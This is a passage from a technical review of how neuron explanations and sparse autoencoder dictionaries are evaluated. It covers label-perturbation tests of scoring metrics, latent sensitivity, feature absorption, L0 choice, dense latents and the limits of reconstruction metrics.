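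They ran both tests on eight sets of units from image classifiers, models of bird attributes, and GPT-2. Most were outputs with a known meaning, such as an ImageNet class or the next token, but two sets came from hidden layers. They also simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present. The table gives the averages for the real units. "Inverse" versions of a score swap the two lists, so the unit's activity is the prediction and the concept is the truth.

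| Result | Scores | Units whose score fell after deletion | Units whose score fell after doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), F1, IoU | 94–99% | 99–100% |
| Favour narrow explanations | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference | 46–64% | 99–100% |
| Favour broad explanations | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, top-and-random correlation | 88–99% | 0–60% |
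| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation, top-and-random rank correlation | 24–80% | 49–70% |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC | 96–99% | 59–96% |

A figure near 50% usually means that the score hardly responds to the change. Deleting labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so it rises or falls slightly by chance, and it fell for 46% of units. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, because adding labels can't reduce the number of firing inputs that have a label. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two lists agree, depends mostly on the many inputs where the unit is silent and the concept is absent.

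The passing scores didn't do equally well on every set of units. On the output units of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units after deletion, and AUPRC fell for 84%. Correlation fell for at least 97% of units in all eight sets, in both tests.

Real mistakes also aren't random. An explanation that is too broad for a terrier unit will probably cover other dogs rather than unrelated objects. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of mistake on ImageNet by replacing the random labels with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The same five scores passed, each decreasing for more than 91% of units.

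Some evaluations can't easily switch to a score that passes the tests. If researchers test the explanation "dog" by comparing generated pictures of dogs with ordinary photographs, they usually count all the ordinary photographs as dog-free, although some show dogs. Because these labels are missing from the start, researchers need a score that doesn't change when labels are missing, but such a score also can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using generated sentences to measure precision but not recall.

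### Units with a known function

A score could pass both tests and still be bad at picking the correct explanation from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with ten sets of units whose function they knew. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They summarised each ranking by its own AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 if the order is random.

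| Score | Average over ten sets |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Top-and-random correlation | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 |

F1 and IoU share a row because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so they always rank explanations the same way. Scores that keep the strength of each activation did somewhat better than those that first sort activations into "on" and "off". Correlation's lead depends partly on good labels. Oikarinen and colleagues used labels predicted by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, in three image settings, and AUPRC did slightly better than correlation in all three.

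Recall does well only when the list of candidate explanations contains no broad ones. It reached 0.999 on 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as candidates. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, both as units and as explanations, recall's result dropped to 0.083, because a unit for one breed of dog has the same recall for "dog" as for the name of the breed. Correlation dropped only from nearly 1 to 0.94.

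### Why rare units are harder to score

Most of the failures come from rarity. If an ideal unit fires on a share *p* of all inputs, and its explanation covers those inputs and an equal number of others, half of the explanation's positive predictions are wrong.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares. Of the inputs that activate the unit, it takes the share that have the label, which is 1 here. Of the inputs that leave the unit silent, it takes the share that don't have the label. The unit is silent on 1 − p of the inputs, and p of all inputs have a wrong label, so this share is (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). Therefore

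balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(2(1 − p))

IoU divides the inputs in both lists, p, by the inputs in either list, 2p, so it is always 0.5. For correlation, the covariance is p − p × 2p = p(1 − 2p), and the two variances are p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − 2p). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

correlation = √((1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)))

| Score of the explanation with twice the right labels | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
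| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.944 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.667 | 0.707 |

For the rarer unit, balanced accuracy is almost perfect even though half the positive labels are wrong, because 99.8% of inputs are negative in both lists. If an explanation covers 100 times as many inputs as it should, 99% of its positive labels are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.95. Its IoU is only 0.01 and its correlation is 0.09.

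SAE latents are often much rarer. In a dictionary of a million latents, with 107 active on an average token, the average latent fires on about one token in 10,000. Doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.00005, and an explanation that covers about 200 times too many tokens can still have a balanced accuracy of 0.99. Researchers therefore need a score such as correlation, F1 or IoU, which doesn't reward an explanation for the many inputs where the latent is inactive.

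The sample matters as much as the formula. In their top-and-random version of correlation, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. As with OpenAI's excerpts, the score can fall only if an extra label turns up among the random inputs. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

This is 93% for p = 0.1, 22% for p = 0.01 and 2.5% for p = 0.001. In their simulations of ideal units, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs, respectively. Correlation computed on all the inputs fell in every run.

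### The cost of a fair sample

Researchers can still oversample strongly activating inputs if they correct for it. An input that was 20 times as likely to be sampled as it would be under random sampling gets one twentieth of the weight. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used this correction in a study with human raters to measure correlation over all inputs instead of recall.

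Having three raters label all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set costs about $600 for a single neuron and explanation, which would have made the study too expensive. Raters also made errors on about 13% of photographs. If only 50 of the 50,000 photographs contain the concept, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them as containing it and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore chose mainly photographs that activated the neuron strongly and were likely to contain the concept according to SigLIP, and they combined the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimates. With 90 photographs and two raters each, the cost fell to $0.72 per explanation. In a trial on five neurons with clear meanings, this procedure estimated the true correlation with an average error of about 12%.

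They then compared five methods of writing explanations on 200 hidden neurons from two image classifiers. The best method averaged a correlation of only 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Rater errors may have lowered these scores, but they would still be low without those errors, since the same methods also scored below 0.3 when SigLIP supplied all the labels. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods use only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and describe them too specifically.

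Explanations limited to one simple concept will always fit a polysemantic neuron badly, so some of this failure is due to the neurons themselves. The study didn't include SAE latents, but the researchers expect descriptions of the strongest examples to work better for them.

### Latents that stay silent on similar text

The label tests need units with a known, well-fitting concept, and nobody has ground-truth concepts for the latents of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data instead. It trains SAEs on activations built from 16,384 known features, and computes the precision, recall and F1 of each latent against the feature it matches best.

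Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, worked with real latents instead. They define a latent's sensitivity as the chance that it fires on text similar to the examples that activate it. This is close to precision but doesn't require a written explanation, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it. Ten were the strongest examples, and five were drawn from the rest with a preference for strong ones. GPT-4.1-mini read the passages and wrote ten new texts with the property they share. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They applied this method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

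Most latents did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. With only ten texts per latent, a few of these low scores may be due to chance. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. But 23 of the 82 fired on at most two, and such a latent has a less than one in 10,000 chance of doing that.

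To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, annotators compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the latents rather than the texts. Someone who relied on such a "harmful requests" latent to monitor a model would miss many harmful requests, even though the latent's examples looked convincing.

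Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any latent that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing when the team shortened its examples. Together these rules removed 51% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The results omit most of the rarest latents, for which the choice of score matters most.

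#### Competition for a place among the active latents

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why rare latents stop activating in TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE scores every latent on each input, keeps the *k* highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. A latent can therefore stop activating because others now score higher, even if its own score has barely changed.

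They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*, and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, which they define as those firing on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the average fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.591 at *k* = 64 and 0.497 at *k* = 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as *k* increased, so the SAEs that reconstructed GPT-2's activations best had the least reliable rare latents.

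With a larger *k*, the scores around the cutoff are closer together. The score gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was below 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. Active latents nearest the cutoff were inactive on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. The researchers then added a training penalty that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty helped less on the language model Qwen2.5 and not at all on Gemma 2.

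The two studies disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with dictionary size and rises slightly when more latents are active at once, the opposite of the GPT-2 result. They averaged over latents of all frequencies that passed their filters, and their largest SAEs use a separate threshold for each latent instead of fixing the number of active latents. They also checked individual tokens, while the GPT-2 study measured sensitivity on the average activation vector of a whole text. A paraphrase can also remove what a latent responds to. For example, a latent for the word "big" should not activate when "large" replaces it. It is safer to conclude that many latents with convincing examples are unreliable than to blame dictionary size or the number of active latents.

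### Scores that favour methods like themselves

Another common evaluation uses a classifier to test methods that pick the neurons most relevant to a concept, such as nouns. A researcher trains the classifier to detect nouns from the selected neurons alone and treats its accuracy as the method's score. Many selection methods also train a classifier, then pick the neurons with the largest weights. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out in 2021 that the score may therefore favour these methods.

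Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, using the language model BERT and parts of speech as the concepts. Ridge and Lasso select neurons by training a linear classifier. Probeless selects the neurons whose average activation differs most between words with the concept and other words, and the IoU method selects those with the highest IoU.

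| Selection method | Accuracy with 30 neurons | Accuracy with 100 neurons | Agreement with other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Ridge had the highest accuracy, but the neurons it chose overlapped less with a ranking pooled from six methods than those chosen by Lasso or Probeless. A bigger problem is that the classifier is right 92% of the time with 100 random neurons, because it can learn the task from almost any large enough group. An accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence that a method found the right neurons.

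Fan and colleagues recommend agreement between methods as a replacement, assuming that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative. This score can also be circular, because methods that share a bias will agree with one another, and three of their six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in how they penalise large weights. Some of Ridge's lead may be real, though, since it tends to select groups of related neurons that work well together.

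Parts of the newer work are circular in a similar way. Oikarinen and colleagues had no correct explanations for the hidden units in their label tests, so they used the concept with the highest IoU. When they changed the labels, IoU and F1 fell for nearly all of these units, as expected for concepts chosen to maximise IoU. Correlation fell for all of them, even though the concepts weren't chosen to maximise it. In the study with human raters, the winning method had learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels, and the researchers also used SigLIP to select photographs and weigh the raters' answers. When they stopped using it to weigh the answers, the same method still came first on both classifiers, but its average correlation dropped from about 0.21 to 0.18 on one and from 0.24 to 0.15 on the other.

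### Necessary but not sufficient

Oikarinen and colleagues present the label tests as a minimum requirement. A score that fails shouldn't be used alone, but a score that passes can have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both tests and came second on units with a known function, but it changes when every activation of a unit rises by the same amount. When the researchers added 1 to all the activations in a model of bird attributes, its result for picking correct explanations fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all the other scores stayed the same. Such a shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it by subtracting a constant. Correlation avoids this problem because it is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's average.

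The ranking of scores on units with a known function is less reliable than the label tests, because most of those units are outputs trained to have a particular meaning, and hidden units may behave differently. But the effect of rarity follows from the formulas, so it applies to any unit.

A unit can also get a passing score by tracking something that merely accompanies the concept. If striped birds in a dataset usually sit on branches, a latent for branches will match the label "striped" quite well. To test for this, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched the latents of image SAEs to human labels with F1, then edited the images to make pairs that differed in one property, such as a plain or striped belly, or in the presence of one object. A latent that tracks that property or object should switch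 on or off with the edit.

SAEs that matched the labels better generally responded better to the edits for pictures of birds, but not for everyday scenes. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the F1 that an untrained SAE of the same size reached by chance. But in three of the four types of SAE, the matched latents in the largest dictionaries responded less reliably when an object disappeared. When each label was matched to only its best latent, F1 and the response to edits were negatively correlated across SAEs.

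All of these tests compare a unit with its inputs, so a latent could respond correctly to every edit and still play no part in the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues say that explaining a unit's effect on the output is equally important and needs different methods. Their own test units include 112 linear probes, small classifiers that they trained to detect bird attributes from CLIP's finished output. A probe can have a high correlation for "striped belly", but it can't affect CLIP's output because it runs after CLIP has finished.

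## Reconstruction error and sparsity as the standard for a good dictionary

All these scores rate a single unit. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have to choose between whole dictionaries of thousands or millions of latents. They have usually chosen by how closely an SAE reconstructs the network's activations and how few latents it uses for each one. Both measures are easy to compute because training already optimizes for them. But they give most weight to features that fire often or strongly, and an SAE can sometimes improve them by merging features that the network represents separately.

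### The training loss

For one activation vector x, the usual loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent *i*. The first term is the squared error: take the difference between x and x̂ in each entry, square it, and add up the squares. The second term is the sum of the latents' activations times λ, a constant that researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers also fix the length of each latent's direction, since the SAE could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the directions to compensate.

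The second term penalizes the sum of activations as a stand-in for the number of active latents, which researchers want to keep low. The number itself can't guide training because it stays the same when an activation drops from 2 to 1.9, while the sum falls. But penalizing the sum also shrinks the activations. Suppose a feature has size c on some input, and a latent points exactly along it with activation z. The loss is (c − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = c − λ/2, or at z = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs a feature of size 5 at 4.5 and ignores one of size 0.4. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes this shrinkage and a second problem, in which a latent that is zero on every input gets no training signal and so stays dead.

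Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* most active latents on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *k* per input across a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how active it is, which reduces the shrinkage.

### Explained variance, L0 and loss recovered

The squared error depends on how large a network's activations are, so researchers usually convert it to explained variance:

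explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing x̄ every time.

A reconstruction score's denominator can make a poor reconstruction look good. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) compares SAEs that activate only eight latents per token, for the middle layers of two language models.

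| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error per token | 44 | 161 |
| Variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Rise in the model's loss with reconstructed activations | 66% | 77% |

The larger model's SAE has nearly four times the squared error but higher explained variance, because the model's activations have 18 times the variance. The log's measure of how widely that variance is spread is 1.18 for this layer, which implies that one direction holds about 92% of it. An SAE that reconstructed only that direction perfectly would score about 0.92, so a score of 0.96 means that the SAE has captured about half of the remaining variance.

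The log doesn't show that larger models are harder to reconstruct, because its SAEs had little training. With ten times as much training and 32 active latents, the SAEs raised the small model's loss by 10% and the large model's by 8%. But the arithmetic of the denominator doesn't depend on training.

L0, the average number of latents active on one input, measures sparsity. A third number, loss recovered, measures what the reconstruction does to the model. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and see how well it predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues give the formula as

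loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation vector.

This score is also easy to overrate, because zeroing a whole layer can severely damage a model. Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction is 3, and the loss with the layer zeroed is 13. Loss recovered is then 10/11, or 91%, even though a rise of 1 in the loss typically cuts the probability of the correct next token to 37% of its original value (e⁻¹). The score also depends only on the probability of the correct token, so a reconstruction could change the probabilities of all the other tokens relative to each other and still get 100%.

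### Comparing designs at the same L0

Explained variance and L0 are each easy to perfect alone, because an SAE with enough active latents can copy any vector and one with no active latents is as sparse as possible. Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of sparsity, plot reconstruction against L0, and prefer the design with the better curve. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented the Gated SAE as a "Pareto improvement", meaning it does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

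A reasonable argument for this practice is that if an activation vector really is the sum of 20 features, then 20 latents along exactly those directions can rebuild it, while most other sets of 20 will leave an error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the implicit premise of SAE evaluation: when few latents may be active, any misaligned direction should hurt the reconstruction badly.

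Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the premise fails. An infinitely large dictionary could have one latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible result on both measures, without explaining anything. The premise also fails in real dictionaries, in less obvious ways that follow from the two terms of the loss.

### What squared error rewards

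Suppose a dictionary leaves out one feature, whose direction is at right angles to all the others. On inputs without the feature, nothing changes. On an input where the feature has size c, the reconstruction lacks a piece of length c, which adds c² to the squared error. If the feature fires on a share *p* of inputs, leaving it out costs on average

cost = p × (average of c² when the feature fires)

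(The constant vector b can recover a little of this by moving towards the feature's average, but for rare features the difference is tiny.)

| Feature | Fires on | Size | Cost of leaving it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common and weak | 5% of inputs | 1 | 0.05 |
| Rare and strong | 0.01% of inputs | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Rare and weak | 0.01% of inputs | 1 | 0.0001 |

The common, weak feature counts 20 times as much in the SAE's objective as the rare, strong one. For the two to count equally, the rare feature would need a size of about 22. The formula doesn't account for what a feature means or what the network does with it, so even a feature for a dangerous behaviour counts for almost nothing if it appears once in 10,000 tokens.

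Leaving a feature out of the dictionary adds even less error if its direction isn't at right angles to the others. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a latent's, the latent can fire in the feature's place and leave only 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the error. This improves the reconstruction, but the latent then responds to two concepts.

One remedy is to change how often features occur in the training data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that an SAE trained on broad text uses its limited latents for frequent, generic patterns, so they trained SAEs on medical text alone. A medical term found in 0.01% of general text might occur in 1% of medical text, and leaving out its feature would then add 100 times as much to the average reconstruction error. They report that this gave the SAEs more latents for medical concepts and improved reconstruction.

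### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct well also find the correct features, using synthetic data built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and generated activation vectors, each the sum of about 20 features. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

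In the more realistic version, the most common features fire on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. The fourth design, Matryoshka, trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

| Design | Features recovered, realistic frequencies | Features recovered, equal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 43% | 99.9% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% | Almost none |

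With realistic frequencies, all four SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, even though one found around five times as many features as the others.

Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most frequent, as the formula predicts. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the rarer half account for only 0.7%. An SAE could ignore the rarer 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose almost no explained variance.

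Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the three weaker designs did even worse when every feature fired equally often. BatchTopK recovered only three features out of 3,200, although all three designs had an explained variance of roughly 0.7. They rebuilt most of each vector from directions that matched none of the real features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the real features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's stricter rule of exactly *k* active latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

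The artificial features fire independently of one another, unlike those in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setup would be harder. They also warn against concluding that TopK is the best design, because its advantage disappeared in their tests on a real language model.

### What sparsity rewards

The second term of the loss causes a different problem when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular vectors of length 1. On the word "short", the activation vector is the sum of the two.

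An SAE with one latent for each feature has two active latents on this word. It could instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keep the "starts with S" latent silent on this word. The reconstruction would still be perfect, but only one latent would be active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that training favours it. If the "short" latent absorbs a fraction δ of the other direction, the sparsity term contributed by the two latents is

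p₁₁ × (2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with only "starts with S". (This leaves out the factor λ.) The squared error is zero for every δ, so the loss falls steadily until δ = 1. Fixing the length of each direction doesn't remove the incentive. The combined direction has length √2, so the single latent has to fire at about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents.

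The resulting "starts with S" latent is hard to describe correctly. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short" or any other word whose own latent has absorbed the first letter. Someone looking at the examples that activate it would see only words starting with S and miss the exceptions.

In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. When they asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent. The effect vanished if they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's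 direction. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, which the SAE had encoded in the "short" latent instead of the "starts with S" latent.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in sparser SAEs and in larger dictionaries. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter latents that were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words starting with their letter. Absorption could help explain why Tian and colleagues found that latents in larger dictionaries more often fail to fire on text that should activate them.

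These rates are probably underestimates, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the main latents for a letter were completely silent and a single other latent clearly had the largest effect. In artificial data, they also saw partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires but more weakly. Partial absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

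### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the number of features that are really active on an average input, although plotting reconstruction against L0 treats it as a free choice. An SAE with an L0 below that value can't represent all the active features, and it reduces its error by mixing features that tend to occur together.

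An SAE can score better with the wrong direction for a feature than with the correct one. Suppose features A and B have size 1 and directions at right angles, A is present in half of the inputs that contain B, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latent for B has the correct direction, the squared error is 0 when B appears alone and 1 when both appear, because A is missing. If the latent's direction is instead tilted 32 degrees towards A, the error rises to 0.28 when B appears alone but falls to 0.10 when both appear, so the total over the two cases drops from 1 to 0.38. Even a very slight tilt helps, because the error it adds grows with the square of the angle, while the error it removes grows in proportion to the angle.

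Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all of them correctly. They then set L0 to 5 and compared a trained SAE with one built from the true features. The trained SAE mixed features together but had a lower squared error (2.73 versus 4.88), so choosing between the two by reconstruction at a given L0 would mean rejecting the correct one.

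In a smaller version with five features, an SAE started training from the correct dictionary, with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and moved away from that dictionary. If two features tend not to occur together, each one's latent picks up a negative amount of the other. Too high an L0 also led to mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when L0 was lowered to the right value, but one that started too low never fully recovered.

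Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in their artificial data. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also detected concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

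The evidence that L0 matters is stronger than the evidence for any specific value. For one Gemma layer, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The earlier work on absorption found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below 200. Even a single SAE may not have one correct L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

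### Latents that fire all the time

Squared error favours frequent features, and SAEs learn some "dense" latents, meaning ones that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These are awkward for a method meant to find sparse features, and most are hard to interpret from the text that activates them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in March 2025 that average interpretability scores hide this problem. A standard evaluation picks latents at random, so it rarely includes dense ones. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50, and 20 of its latents fire on half of all tokens. Those 20 are 0.2% of the dictionary, but they account for ten of the 50 latents active on an average token. Smith and colleagues therefore explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

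Researchers should train SAEs to avoid dense latents if those latents are faults, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives some evidence that they are. Among the densest latents in SAEs for GPT-2, it often found pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. It conjectured that these pairs are "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent cancelling the other's false activations. But in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about penalising dense latents, a reader objected that such latents might represent something the network keeps active most of the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less accurate.

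In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are just a product of the training method. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of a late layer in Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. If the training method alone produced dense latents, they should have appeared in both cases.

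A simple explanation for the opposite pairs is that a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a shorter workshop paper, found that the two members of most pairs never fire together. This makes it unlikely that one cancels the other, since both would have to be active. The paper also found that the dense latents span a similar space in SAEs trained from different random starting points, though the individual latents differ.

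Sun and colleagues identified several functions of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which the model can use at every position. Others make all words with a certain first letter more or less likely. One pair correlates strongly with how uncertain the model is about the next token. Ablating the pair lowered that uncertainty, which is evidence that the model uses this direction.

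Another group of latents seems to follow the current topic, and their meaning changes from text to text. In one text, the two members of a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from press conferences. Steering with the most effective pairs pushed the model's writing towards the matching topic in the same text. When a language model judge saw examples from that text, it could usually tell which member of the pair a continuation matched, and only 2–5% of cases were unclear. When the examples came from other texts, 53–80% were unclear. A score that requires one description to hold for all inputs would rate such a latent as uninterpretable, even though it has a clear effect in each text.

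The retraining experiment shows that the activations contain something dense, but not that each dense latent is one feature of the network. The instability across random starting points suggests that the SAE often finds the right space but divides it up arbitrarily. Dense latents are therefore a poor reason to reject a dictionary, but their individual labels need more caution than usual.

### Errors that do more damage than random ones

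Explained variance measures the size of an SAE's error but not its direction. In a 2024 experiment on GPT-2, discussed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gurnee tested whether the direction matters. He replaced residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. He then replaced the same activations with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The SAE reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer.

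Shrunken activations didn't explain the gap. Neither did errors building up across a text, since the gap remained when he replaced the vector of only one token. For SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Replacing one attention output is a much smaller change than replacing the residual stream, which carries the sum of everything earlier layers computed.

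A random error may simply be unusually harmless. Suppose the model's output depends equally on just 100 of the 768 directions at some point in GPT-2. A random error has on average 13% of its squared length in those 100 directions, and the rest has no effect. An SAE's error is the missing part of a real activation vector, so it is more likely than a random vector to lie in directions that the model uses. For small errors, the change in the output grows with the squared length in those directions, so an SAE error with 39% in them would do three times the damage of a random error of the same size. This would explain the difference without the SAE doing anything strange, but explained variance would still give a false picture of how much the reconstruction leaves out.

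*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found that a linear function of the original activation vector can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The unpredictable half of the error appears to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might still learn, and SAEs trained on it did worse. Some of the error may therefore come from the SAE itself, and adding latents might not remove it.

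### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction has practical advantages over other scores. It requires no raters, labels or language model, and it uses every input and every latent. It also varies little between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE from three random starting points, and the standard deviation of explained variance was at most 0.001, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for two scores based on detecting concepts and editing facts. They also compared trained SAEs with versions whose main parts they had fixed at or near random values. Explained variance was significantly higher for the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons. The concept-detection score was higher in 21 and the fact-editing score in 20.

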